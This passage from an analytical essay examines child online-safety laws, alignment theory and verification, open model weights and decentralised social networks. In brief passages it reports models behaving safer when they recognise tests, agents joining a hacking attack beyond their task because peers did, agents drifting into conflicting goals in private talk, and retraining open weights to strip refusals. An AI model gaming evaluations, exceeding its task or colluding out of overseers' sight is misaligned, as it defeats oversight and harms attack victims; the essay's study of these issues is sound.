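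*Nerd Harder* (2025) finds the same overconfidence in design in child safety laws from California to Brussels. Neither paper rejects all regulation of design. Angel and boyd want legislators to stop companies from using manipulative designs, and to work out what a "digital seatbelt" might be and require it. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, boyd argues that regulation can reduce some risks but can't eliminate them, and can create new ones.

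### Age checks and displacement

A rule requiring age checks is more like a seatbelt rule than a duty to prevent depression, because a regulator can specify exactly what a site must do and test whether the site has done it. Whether the checks protect children depends on how children respond to them.

Experience with an older American rule gives reason to doubt age checks. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data about children under 13. Many companies responded by declaring that their services were only for older users and asking people their age at sign-up. Angel and boyd cite research from 2011 showing that parents helped their children lie. If a ten-year-old claims to be 13, the account will also list the child as 18 at age 15, and any protections for teenagers will switch off three years early.

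Newer laws require more than a typed birthday, but people can still get around them. ITIF's *How to Address Children's Online Safety in the United States* (2024) describes a 2022 Louisiana law, the first of several in American states, that requires age verification on websites where at least a third of the content is adult. The law doesn't cover a site where a quarter of the content is adult. In the UK, sites that carry pornography have had to check ages since July 2025. People can avoid the check by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country, or by finding a site that ignores the law.

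VPN use makes the most readily available figures, those for site traffic, hard to interpret. If every visitor in Britain switched to a VPN, a site would record no British visitors, though just as many people in Britain would be using it. Visits also fall when adults choose not to prove their age. A drop in traffic therefore doesn't show how many children have stopped seeing pornography.

Counting accounts has similar problems. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A child whose account is closed may have others, or may open a new one with a false age. Children can also watch videos on some platforms without logging in, but then they lose whatever protections came with a teenager's account.

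Displacement can undo much of what a check achieves. Suppose children have 100 harmful exposures a month on a video service, and an age check removes 60 of them. The service can truthfully announce a 60% fall. But if 40% of the removed exposures, or 24, move with the children to another service where exposure is 1.5 times as high, those 24 become 36. Children then have 40 harmful exposures on the first service and 36 on the second, so the total has fallen by only 24%, from 100 to 76.

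More generally, if a check removes *R* exposures but a share *d* of them moves to places where exposure is *m* times as high, the net fall is *R*(1 − *dm*). The benefit disappears when *dm* reaches 1. If *m* is 1.5, that happens when two-thirds of the removed exposures move. If 70% moved, children would have 103 harmful exposures, slightly more than before the check.

The average also hides differences among children. Those who stay on the first service, or give up, are better off, while those who move are worse off than they would be without the check. Angel and boyd cite research showing that children who suffer abuse offline are also most at risk online. If those children are more likely to move, a check could reduce harm overall while increasing it for them.

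Character.AI, a companion chatbot service on which people talk to invented characters, had faced lawsuits from parents whose children had died. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, after first limiting them to two hours a day. The gradual reduction was sensible, since some teenagers may have depended on the characters and found a sudden loss distressing. But a lonely teenager who can't talk to a character there can still talk to a general-purpose chatbot or use a smaller companion service with weaker checks. Character.AI could tell from its own figures that minors had stopped chatting on its service, but not where they went.

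To measure the effect of any of these rules, researchers would have to follow children instead of services. They could ask the same children about everything they use, before and after a rule takes effect, and compare the changes with those among similar children in a place without the rule.

### What platforms say about their own features

Platforms were offering youth safety features long before these laws, and rarely said how well the features worked. In *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026) examined 352 press releases and safety pages that YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Meta published from 2019 to 2024. They identified 30 kinds of feature, from message restrictions to time limits. Almost a third of the mentions were about what young people see, and only 3.1% were about who can get onto the platform. Most age checks for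 access relied on users to report their own age.

The claims often lacked evidence that anyone could verify. YouTube announced that a new classifier would remove twice as many predatory comments but did not say what share the old one caught, so the change could mean going from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. It was also often unclear whether a feature was available. Meta described its protection against nude images in messages as "rolling out globally" but elsewhere warned users that it might not be available in their location.

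Ma and colleagues studied what companies claimed and did not test the features, so a feature with no published evidence may still work. They mention some independent tests. One researcher set up accounts for imaginary users aged 13 and 23. Instagram's video feed showed both of them similar amounts of sexually suggestive material, while TikTok showed less explicit material to the 13-year-old. Another group found that parental controls on YouTube reduced children's exposure to inappropriate content and had the welcome ripple effect of more conversations between parents and children.

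Many features also depend on people choosing to use them. Bright, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,067 British adults in January 2023, before the UK's age checks, for *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms*. More than 80% had used at least one tool such as blocking, reporting or limiting replies, but satisfaction was generally low. People knew more about tools for responding to harm than about tools for preventing it, and those who had already seen harmful content were more likely to use the tools. Bright and colleagues call this "learning the hard way". Children should not have to learn this way, which is a reason to turn protections on by default.

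### Incentives and partial protection

Defenders of safety by design, the principle that companies should build protections into a service from the start, can reply that companies also adapt to laws. In 2019 American regulators fined YouTube and the company that became TikTok for breaking the 1998 privacy law. YouTube later required creators to label videos made for children, and said it did so to comply with that law. This shows that legal pressure can change a product, but not that the change makes children safer. Angel and boyd reply that there is no evidence that a duty of care would lead to better design.

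A better-designed duty could produce that evidence. Companies currently decide which results to publish, and they have little reason to announce that a feature failed. A law could require them to test each feature against a comparison group and give the results to independent researchers. A company can fulfil a duty to find out what works even if it can't control how teenagers treat each other.

Partial protection may also be worth having. In the example above, a check that loses more than half its effect to displacement still prevents 24 of every 100 harmful exposures. A determined 16-year-old will probably get around an age check, but an eight-year-old who follows a link by accident probably won't try. For children like that, *d* may be close to zero and the check may be nearly as effective as it appears.

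A legislator has to weigh this benefit against the check's drawbacks for everyone else. Every adult who uses the site has to prove their age, and some will hand over identity documents that thieves could steal. Some teenagers will lose contact with friends or with people who understand them. These drawbacks are much the same whether the check prevents 60 exposures or 24, so a legislator who relies on the service's own figure could approve a check whose drawbacks outweigh its benefit.

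## Whether safety can be a property of an AI model alone

Human reviewers and age checks are safeguards around an AI system. Many developers also want to build safety into the model itself, so that it behaves well whoever uses it. This is the aim of alignment, which means making an AI system act in line with the intentions or values of its developers, its users or the public.

Critics attack an ambitious version of the idea, in which training makes a model aligned, tests confirm it, and the model is then safe to use. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes this as the assumption that a system is safe if it does what it is told. Buyers sometimes seem to assume something similar. According to Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because the company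 claimed that its training method produces value-aligned models. They add that nobody had independently evaluated the method. Their source is earlier work by one of them, and the Parliament might give a different account.

The computer scientist Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that alignment has no well-defined target, that nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will meet a target even when someone fixes one, and that systems that do meet it can still harm society.

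### How training turns preferences into behaviour

A language model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues. This makes it fluent, but it may continue a threat as readily as a thank-you note. To change that, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, whose scores predict which answers people would pick. They then gradually adjust the first model's weights so that it writes answers with higher scores.

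If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, a standard formula gives the predicted probability that a person picks A as 1/(1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ). A one-point lead means that about 73% of people would pick A, and a three-point lead means about 95%. The formula doesn't include people's reasons for choosing. If 73% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, the blunt answer scores a point more, and training pushes the chatbot towards bluntness with everyone, including people who, like the other 27%, prefer the gentle answer.

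Another method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, developers write principles, and an AI model uses them to judge answers in place of many of the human raters.

All of these methods train the chatbot on a stand-in for what people want. Großmann cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which, judged by a more reliable standard, training a model harder against a reward model first improved its answers and then made them worse.

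### Whether alignment has a definite target

Großmann points out that people use "misaligned" in two ways. Some mean that a system's behaviour departs from a target set in advance, and others mean that its results were bad. Judging by results leads to odd conclusions. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its developers would have been delighted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, the system would count as having been misaligned all along, even though no test in 2000 could have revealed it.

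A developer who wants a testable property therefore has to choose a target in advance. Großmann takes a list of candidates from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can conflict even for one person. Someone who tells a chatbot to write a furious resignation letter may have an interest in not sending it.

What counts as safe can also change, and AI may contribute to the change. If people who talk to AI agents every day gradually come to accept agents making decisions for them, an agent that fails a safety test today for overstepping might pass the same test in ten years without having changed.

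Researchers often leave the target of alignment vague. Smart and colleagues read 94 influential papers on value alignment, published up to 2024, and found that most didn't define values and used people's preferences as a substitute. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment". Some researchers mean that an AI system reliably does the task it is given. Others mean that it doesn't create or worsen harmful trends in society, and others that a very capable future system won't pursue goals of its own and take control from people.

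This shows that alignment has no single target, which is a weaker claim than saying it is not well defined. A company can publish rules for its chatbot and measure how often the chatbot breaks them, but it can't measure whether the rules are right for everyone. Gabriel and Keeling suggest choosing the rules through a fair procedure, though Großmann replies that people would then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair.

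### Vagueness that a formula cannot remove

Writing the rules down can also be premature. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn a standard, from normative indeterminacy, where people have yet to settle on one.

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to answer patients' messages. If the hospital doesn't know whether patients want reminders in the morning or the evening, it can ask them. But doctors, patients and relatives could reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot should alert a patient's family when the patient writes about suicide. Until someone decides, there is no correct answer for the chatbot to learn, however much data the hospital collects.

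Some of these decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which the options matter a great deal but differ so much in kind that they are not equal and neither is better. Choosing between the patient's privacy and protection may be one. A formula can trade one against the other once somebody has weighted them, but choosing the weights is the hard choice. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give everyone affected a way to object, and to treat dissent as evidence that the specification needs to change.

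They go further and argue that deliberation should be the goal of AI safety, not just a procedure for achieving it. This seems too strong, because the hospital could deliberate, reach a wise decision and still install a chatbot that doesn't follow it. But they are right that an engineer who picks the weights alone has made a political decision, perhaps without noticing.

Such arguments are often called "sociotechnical". Researchers at the Tavistock Institute in Britain coined the word after a mine's owners asked them why coal miners were resisting new technology that had improved their working conditions. They found that the miners valued working in small teams and had organised their communities around it. The word has since spread in AI, but its meaning varies. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) reports early findings from a review that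 began with 1,525 search results. Some authors use the word mainly to make a technical product look legitimate. Others use it to change how developers work, or to criticise the distribution of power behind the technology.

Mehrotra and colleagues don't count how many papers do each. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on "sociotechnical alignment" and give counts for a related question, what the papers treat as the problem. They used software to group the abstracts by vocabulary.

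| Main concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | 75 |
| Bias and fairness | 45 |
| Safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests | 32 |
| Human values | 28 |
| Fitting individual users | 25 |
| Moral judgement | 22 |
| Working across languages | 21 |
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 17 |
| Cultural differences | 16 |

Values, morals and culture together account for 66 papers, less than a quarter of the total. The largest group mostly uses preference ratings without a theory of what underlies them, and the safety papers often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suit the system's users. All the papers come from one archive of language-processing research, so the proportions could be quite different in philosophy or law.

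### What proofs and tests can guarantee

Großmann's second claim is that even if the hospital settles on its rules, nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will follow them. Some of the support for this claim comes from theorems in computer science, which are easy to overinterpret.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no program can read the code of any possible AI model and always report correctly whether all of the model's answers will obey a given rule. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. The model would break the rule if the verifier reported that it would obey, and would obey the rule otherwise, so the verifier would be wrong about that model.

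This leaves open whether someone can prove that a particular model is safe. An ordinary neural network with inputs of a fixed size always finishes its calculation, so a tester could in principle try every input, but in practice there are far too many. A 100-character message, stored at 8 bits per character, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, which is more than 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts already proved safe, instead of training a model first and trying to prove its properties later.

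For narrow tasks, researchers have even proved properties of trained networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 units that either pass a signal on or output zero. Checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A naive check might have to try 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units, but the researchers' program could ignore many of the units when checking a given property. They proved, for example, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if it is close and on a collision course.

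The theorems therefore describe the worst case, as Großmann acknowledges, and many useful cases are easier. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* (2026) argues that no verification method can be sound (it never certifies an unsafe system), complete (it certifies every safe one) and fast enough to use all at once. A regulator could manage without completeness, but it would then turn away some safe systems whose makers can't prove that they are safe.

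In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) call neural network verification an open problem despite years of effort. Their competition awards a tool 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one, a sensible penalty when a false assurance could be worse than none.

A chatbot is harder to verify than the drone system, partly because it is larger and partly because engineers can express the drone's rules in distances, speeds and angles, while nobody knows how to write "don't help anyone plan an attack" in that form. Melo and colleagues also admit that the main practical difficulty is defining what counts as an aligned answer, so the second claim leads back to the first.

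Chatbot developers mostly rely on tests. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the model could still fail three times in 10,000, which would be 3,000 failures a day across ten million daily conversations. This is why *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the 0.1% of cases that a model fails as more informative than a score of 99.9%.

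The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the tests, but people who want to misuse a chatbot look for prompts on which it fails. The model may also behave differently when it is tested. Großmann cites a study in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is.

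Großmann is right that nobody can offer a general guarantee of safety for a chatbot, but no car comes with one either. *Unsafe at any AUC* uses cars to argue that safety cannot mean eliminating every failure, and that the whole system has to make failures survivable. Whether 3,000 failures a day are survivable depends on what they are. A company can apologise for 3,000 rude answers, but if its chatbot helps 3,000 people make a pathogen, no safeguards around the chatbot are likely to be enough to contain the harm.

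### How well-behaved agents can do harm together

Großmann's third claim would hold even if the first two problems went away. For example, a town's planning office might be able to read 200 objections a month and receive about 50, because writing one takes an evening. If residents then got AI agents that could write an objection in seconds, 600 might arrive each month, which is more than the office can read. This could happen even if every objection were honest, polite and relevant, and every agent did exactly what its user asked.

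The backlog grows by 400 objections a month. After six months the office has 2,400 unread, which would take a year to clear even if no more arrived. A resident who then objects that a new building would block a fire exit may wait a year for anyone to read the objection. If only one agent filed fewer objections, it would weaken its own user's case and barely shorten the queue.

The example follows a point that Großmann takes from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, that many institutions depend on the effort it takes to use them. Großmann also describes a model of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. In the model, sending more police to a district leads to more recorded crime there, which leads the software to send still more police. This cycle can escalate uncontrollably even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go.

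An alignment researcher could object that the planning agents weren't really aligned, because an agent that cared about the town would have foreseen the queue. That is a fair use of the word, but if alignment includes every effect on society, an aligned system is safe by definition and no developer can test for alignment before release. Developers can test whether a system follows the user's honest instructions, but the planning office still fails when alignment means only that. Großmann's argument works best as a warning against proving alignment in the narrow sense and then claiming the benefits of the broad one.

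Experiments with groups of agents also suggest that safety isn't a property of the model alone. Großmann reports that Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models that Anthropic had trained to follow its constitution for Claude. The organisations met business goals more effectively than single models but did worse on ethical criteria. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents spoke could substantially alter the group's decisions. In a study by Nakamura and colleagues, agents that shared a cooperative goal sometimes drifted into conflicting goals when they could talk privately, though they didn't always collude after discussing it.

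As Großmann admits, none of these studies started with agents shown to be perfectly aligned, so they can't prove that perfect alignment fails in groups. They are more relevant to the imperfect agents that companies deploy. The evaluator METR investigated a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

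### The alignment researchers' reply

Alignment researchers can reply that hardly any of them claim that alignment is enough. The nearest example in Großmann's paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to stop AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem. Großmann takes this to mean that development could then safely resume. But the institute's statement is about extinction, and it only makes solving alignment a condition for continuing development. The institute could still think that aligned systems could overwhelm a planning office.

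Other researchers openly reject the stronger view. Anthropic has written that aligning each agent doesn't ensure that agents will coordinate. A widely cited survey by Ji and colleagues treats governance as part of alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues propose safety guarantees for AI that depend on an accurate model of the world and a good specification. Smart and colleagues say the field believes alignment would avert catastrophe, but that belief is narrower than the one Wa Nkongolo describes. If the story about the European Parliament is accurate, the criticism that people treat alignment as sufficient for safety therefore fits marketing and procurement better than it fits alignment research.

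Many researchers claim that alignment is necessary. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which wants AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harm, argues that developers who can't make a system follow their intentions are unlikely to make it serve anything more complicated. It credits safety work with raising models' refusal rate for harmful requests from almost zero to more than 97%. Some critics agree. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024) argues that regulators and technologists focus too much on technical solutions, but calls such work "necessary for safe AI". Großmann also wants technical alignment to complement political and institutional measures.

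Another reply is that some outcomes are bad by every culture's standards. People in different countries disagree about jokes at the expense of a church, but no culture would approve of an AI system that killed most of humanity. Researchers who worry about a takeover can therefore leave many disputes about values unsettled. Großmann objects that this assumes people can identify catastrophic risks in advance, when small changes in a complex society may combine in ways that nobody foresees. This is a good point about the causes of a catastrophe, but the outcome would still be clearly bad. The reply therefore weakens the first claim, although developers still have to find out which behaviour would lead to such an outcome.

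This difference in aims also affects what researchers should work on. Jha and colleagues give the example of making language models state fewer falsehoods. Someone worried about misinformation would welcome this, but someone worried about an AI takeover might object, because a more accurate model is also more capable, and more dangerous if its goals are wrong.

The reply's strongest point is that institutions can't govern systems that nobody can steer. A law can require a company to stop its model from doing something, but unless the company knows how to change the model's behaviour, it can comply only by switching the model off. Großmann's own proposals depend on developers having this control. If agents begin to overwhelm public submission systems, he wants developers and institutions to respond together. The planning office could ask developers to limit each resident to one objection a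 month, but even if the developers agreed, the queue would shrink only if the agents kept to the limit.

Großmann also worries that waiting for a solution to alignment will delay measures that society already needs, but he offers no evidence of such a delay. The planning office could merge duplicate objections or put urgent ones first without waiting for alignment to be solved. Those measures would do little against an agent that had broken into the office's computers.

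## Open, decentralised and neutral systems: claims that design liberates

Designers also build features to free people from whoever controls a system. People can run and alter an open-weight chatbot without its developer's permission. A decentralised network has many independent operators, so no one company can shut everybody out. A neutral chatbot would not push its owner's politics on its users.

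Features like these give people a capacity, but they don't determine who will use it or for what. Suppose a town puts its planning records online. A resident can now check whether a neighbour's extension is legal, and a property company with three analysts can search every file for land to buy cheaply. Both have the same access, but the company will probably get more out of it. The town still runs the website and could quietly remove an embarrassing file. To predict who will benefit from the website, we need to know who has the skill and money to use it, and who can change it or switch it off.

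### Technology as an amplifier

Kentaro Toyama, who studies technology in poor countries, argues more generally in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) that technology multiplies what people are already able and willing to do. Many development projects assume instead that a computer adds some benefit wherever it goes. In Toyama's account, a well-run school gains a lot from computers, a school without competent teachers gains almost nothing, and a corrupt office may become more corrupt.

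Giving everyone the same technology therefore tends to widen gaps. Richer people can afford more of it, and companies design it for them. Even with equal access, people differ in what they can do with it. Toyama imagines giving a researcher and a poor farmer each an internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise money for charity. The researcher would raise far more, thanks to education and contacts. People also differ in what they want from a computer, and after 14 hours of manual labour most would choose a film over an accounting lesson.

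Toyama's main example is the telecentre, a room of computers in a poor village. Supporters hoped telecentres would bring education and medical advice, and one paper suggested they could double village incomes. Some did help, as when a video call with an agriculture expert saved a farmer's okra crop. But most telecentres could not cover their running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within a few years. In India they often stood in the upper-caste part of the village, which kept lower-caste people away. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

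The thesis can become circular if we infer that people had the capacity because the technology worked. Toyama reports that public library computers in the United States have particularly helped people on low incomes, and attributes this to better schooling and stronger institutions. That may be right, but a proper test would measure capacity before the computers arrive. Mark Warschauer's research, which Toyama cites, comes closer. In the American schools he studied, computers helped where teaching was already strong and did nothing, or did harm, where schools were struggling with the basics.

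### One Laptop per Child in Peru

One Laptop per Child began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2005 with a plan to give a cheap, sturdy laptop to every child in poor regions. It reached 40 countries. Peru handed out about 902,000 laptops, more than any other country, and chose some of the schools at random, so researchers could measure the effect.

In the first trial, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues studied 318 rural primary schools after 15 months (*Technology and child development*). The programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, and pupils used them much more at school and at home, but their maths and language scores did not improve. An earlier version of the study, *Technology and Child Development* (2012), did report some gains in general cognitive skills.

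Perhaps 15 months was too short for teachers to learn what to do with the laptops. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) therefore followed a separate group of schools for ten years. According to the paper's 2024 draft, the government drew lots among 956 poor rural schools. The researchers left out the schools in the first trial and one-teacher schools, which all got laptops anyway. This left 296 schools due to receive laptops and 235 that were not. The laptops came with about 200 e-books and 39 applications but no internet access.

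Test scores did not clearly improve over the years. The draft rules out average gains of more than 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. A gain of 0.05 would move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile nationally. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. Pupils with laptops were no more likely to finish school or enrol at university, and the early gain in cognitive skills did not reappear.

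*The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives some reasons. More teachers received training in the schools with laptops, but their digital skills were no better, and classroom use of computers rose only a little. Pupils became good at using the program's laptop but hardly better with ordinary computers, and no better with the internet. The comparison schools later received some laptops too, which could have hidden a benefit. However, the results are the same for the early years, when the gap in access was larger.

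The trial is strong evidence that laptops don't improve learning by themselves. It fits the amplification thesis but doesn't prove it, because all the schools were poor and rural and we can't tell whether the same laptops would have helped in a good school. Lakdawala and colleagues studied Peruvian schools that received internet access and found that test scores were 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations higher after one year and 0.06 to 0.11 higher after five. The government did not assign access at random, so other changes may have contributed. But the growing effect suggests that schools can develop the capacity to use a technology after it arrives, which is more hopeful than Toyama's account.

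### Open model weights

People who download an open-weight model can inspect it as well as use it, but they still need computers to train the next model, and they usually don't get the training data.

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that open models can be easier to inspect, reuse and build on, but argue that openness does not redistribute power. A few large companies still control the computing power, the data and the routes by which products reach users. Openness can even help those companies, since outsiders improve their tools for free.

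Hardware is a small-scale example of this. A model with 31 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 62 gigabytes of memory just to load. That is far more than an ordinary laptop has, although compression can shrink the model with some loss of quality. The small safety filter that Azime and colleagues trained for African languages needs only about half a gigabyte, so it would fit on a cheap phone.

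That filter is also good evidence for openness, because the researchers could adapt a model to languages its developer had neglected without persuading the developer that those languages mattered. Open weights help with scrutiny too. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that models detect harmful requests even in languages in which they often fail to refuse them, which a researcher with only a chat window could not have discovered.

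Outsiders can sometimes undo a government's control in the same way. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, and in 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons. This doesn't help someone in China who uses DeepSeek's own app, but other versions of the model don't have to keep the censorship.

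People can use the same technique to remove a refusal to help with a cyberattack. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, so closed weights would not have stopped all of the attacks. The centre also said that the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Reliance on good practice again favours organisations with competent staff.

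Widder, Whittaker and West are right that open weights don't redistribute the resources needed to build AI. Azime and colleagues still started from models that someone else had paid to train, and if developers stop releasing weights, people who adapt them will be left with ageing copies. But developers can't take those copies back, which gives someone adapting a model for a clinic a real form of independence. For the same reason, nobody can recall a model that turns out to be useful to attackers.

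### How Mastodon and Bluesky divide control

Decentralisation means spreading control of a network among separate operators. In its *Federation Architecture Overview* (2023), Bluesky complained that one private company usually owns everyone's data and chooses what they see, and that people who leave can't take their posts and followers with them. It said its protocol, the shared technical rules its network runs on, would change this.

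Mastodon consists of thousands of servers, each with its own operator and rules. Users on one server can follow people on another, but either server's operator can block the other server entirely. In *There Are No Instances in atproto*, Abramov (2026) compares these servers to countries because each user lives in one.

Bluesky's protocol separates storing posts from displaying them. Abramov compares it to blogging, where people can publish on any site and a reader app gathers the posts from all of them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes the main parts.

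| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Personal data server | Stores a user's posts, likes and other records |
| Relay | Collects new records from all the servers into one public stream |
| Labeller | Marks posts or accounts, for example as spam or pornography |
| Feed generator | Selects posts for a particular feed |
| App View | Assembles what people see and applies the labels |

Different people can run each part of Bluesky's network. A user who dislikes the company behind Bluesky could keep an account on a friend's server, subscribe to another group's labels and read posts through another app. *Bluesky Report*, a newsletter about the network, describes the first people to use Bluesky without any of the company's infrastructure.

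Most people use the defaults, however. Bluesky's own labeller applies automatically to everyone who signs up, but users have to seek out the others. The company also runs labellers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with demands from national authorities. These apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't change the settings. So far Turkey's labeller has hidden only 25 accounts and six posts, and those for India and Russia have issued no labels. But these labellers give a government a way to have posts hidden without controlling the protocol or persuading thousands of operators.

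The open design does clearly make scrutiny easier. Bluesky publishes its moderation labels, so Singh and colleagues could check them without the company's permission. They agreed with 83.7% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 labelled posts. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as Bluesky had labelled, which means it had caught about 22% of them. The researchers judged the posts themselves, and others might judge them differently. But outsiders can rarely make even a rough estimate like this for conventional platforms, which keep their moderation records private.

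### How concentrated the networks are

The website Are We Decentralized Yet? tracks how evenly accounts are spread across servers. It uses the Shannon index, an ecological measure of species diversity. If *p* is one server's share of the accounts, the index is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the servers. Unlike a count of servers, the index falls when accounts are concentrated on one of them. Ten servers with equal shares score 2.3. If one of the ten has 91% of the accounts and the others have 1% each, the score is 0.5, lower than for a network split evenly between two servers.

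In *Are we decentralised yet?*, Belshaw (2025) concluded from the site's August 2025 figures that Bluesky was decentralised in theory but not yet in practice. Suder (2025), who tracks where accounts are stored, counted about 2,000 independent data servers early that year. But nearly all of them were enthusiasts' personal servers, and the "vast, vast majority" of users were on Bluesky's own servers. In *Introducing Hubble*, fig (2026) reported that by March 2026 the number of people using other hosts was growing every week.

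Mastodon is less concentrated, but its users are far from evenly spread across servers. The original server, mastodon.social, had 263,283 active users in the month to 10 September, according to mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026). Recent counts for the whole network range from about 670,000 to 850,000, so this server has roughly a third of the total. In a small survey by Mastodon (2026), 24 of 99 respondents named mastodon.social as their home server.

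This concentration can happen without anyone planning it. *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026) attributes it partly to large servers with popular posts, which attract more users, and partly to a few hosting companies that are cheaper and easier to use. It also describes Bluesky's relays as costly to run, but this may be out of date, since fig explains that relays became cheap once a protocol change let them stop storing a full copy of everyone's data. Engineers can reduce such technical costs much more easily than they can persuade people to leave the server their friends are on.

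The Shannon index also measures only where accounts are stored. A network could have a thousand data servers of equal size while everyone reads it through one company's app, and that company would still decide what most people see.

### Old hierarchies on new networks

A perfectly even network might still not feel free to everyone on it. In November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Hendrix (2022) interviewed the philosopher Johnathan Flowers for *The Whiteness of Mastodon*. Flowers argued that a network takes on the habits of its users, and that most of Mastodon's users were white. Some servers, for example, expected people to put a content warning on any discussion of racism, not just on racist or violent material. Black users who objected were often told to start their own server.

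Starting a server takes money and, more importantly, moderators. Flowers points out that volunteers on a server for people of colour would have to read racist abuse all day to keep it away from everyone else. Other servers could then block the whole community at once, which Flowers likens to white flight. Flowers told Hendrix that this is not a technical problem and doesn't have a technical solution.

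This is one person's argument and experience, and it doesn't establish whether abuse was more common on Mastodon than on Twitter. Flowers also praised the moderators of the server they had joined, who had blocked several harassers before Flowers noticed them. Local control worked well there because the moderators were capable. *The Activist's Guide* similarly describes communities that block servers promoting hate speech. People can use blocking to keep racists out, but also to avoid hearing about racism.

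Blacksky, a project by and for Black users, has since taken up the suggestion to build its own service on Bluesky's protocol. It hosts accounts and, according to *Bluesky Report*, built its own relay, which others can use. This shows that an open protocol can give a marginalised group real independence. The project also needed people with unusual technical skill, as Toyama would expect. In *Labour pains*, Spencer-Smith and Tomaz (2025) find that the tension between central and local control on Mastodon differs between the Global North and South, and warn that growth may intensify this tension.

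### Who decides what is neutral

Mitra and colleagues think decentralisation is not enough, for similar reasons. They also worry about direct control over what chatbots say, and describe three cases as attempts at capture: an American order against "woke AI", China's content rules and the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. The people responsible for them describe their aims very differently.

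In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells federal agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these two principles into their contracts. Mitra and colleagues argue that the order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideology that models should exclude, and so pressures companies to adopt the government's politics. The order covers only government purchases, but it could affect other users too, because a company may not want to maintain a separate version for them.

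The principles of truthfulness and neutrality can conflict. If the evidence supports a claim that one party rejects, a truthful answer will look partisan to that party. A tester could ask a chatbot for essays for and against a tax and check that both are equally good. The same test would be absurd for essays on whether vaccines cause autism. Someone has to decide whether a question about systemic racism should be treated like the one about the tax or the one about vaccines.

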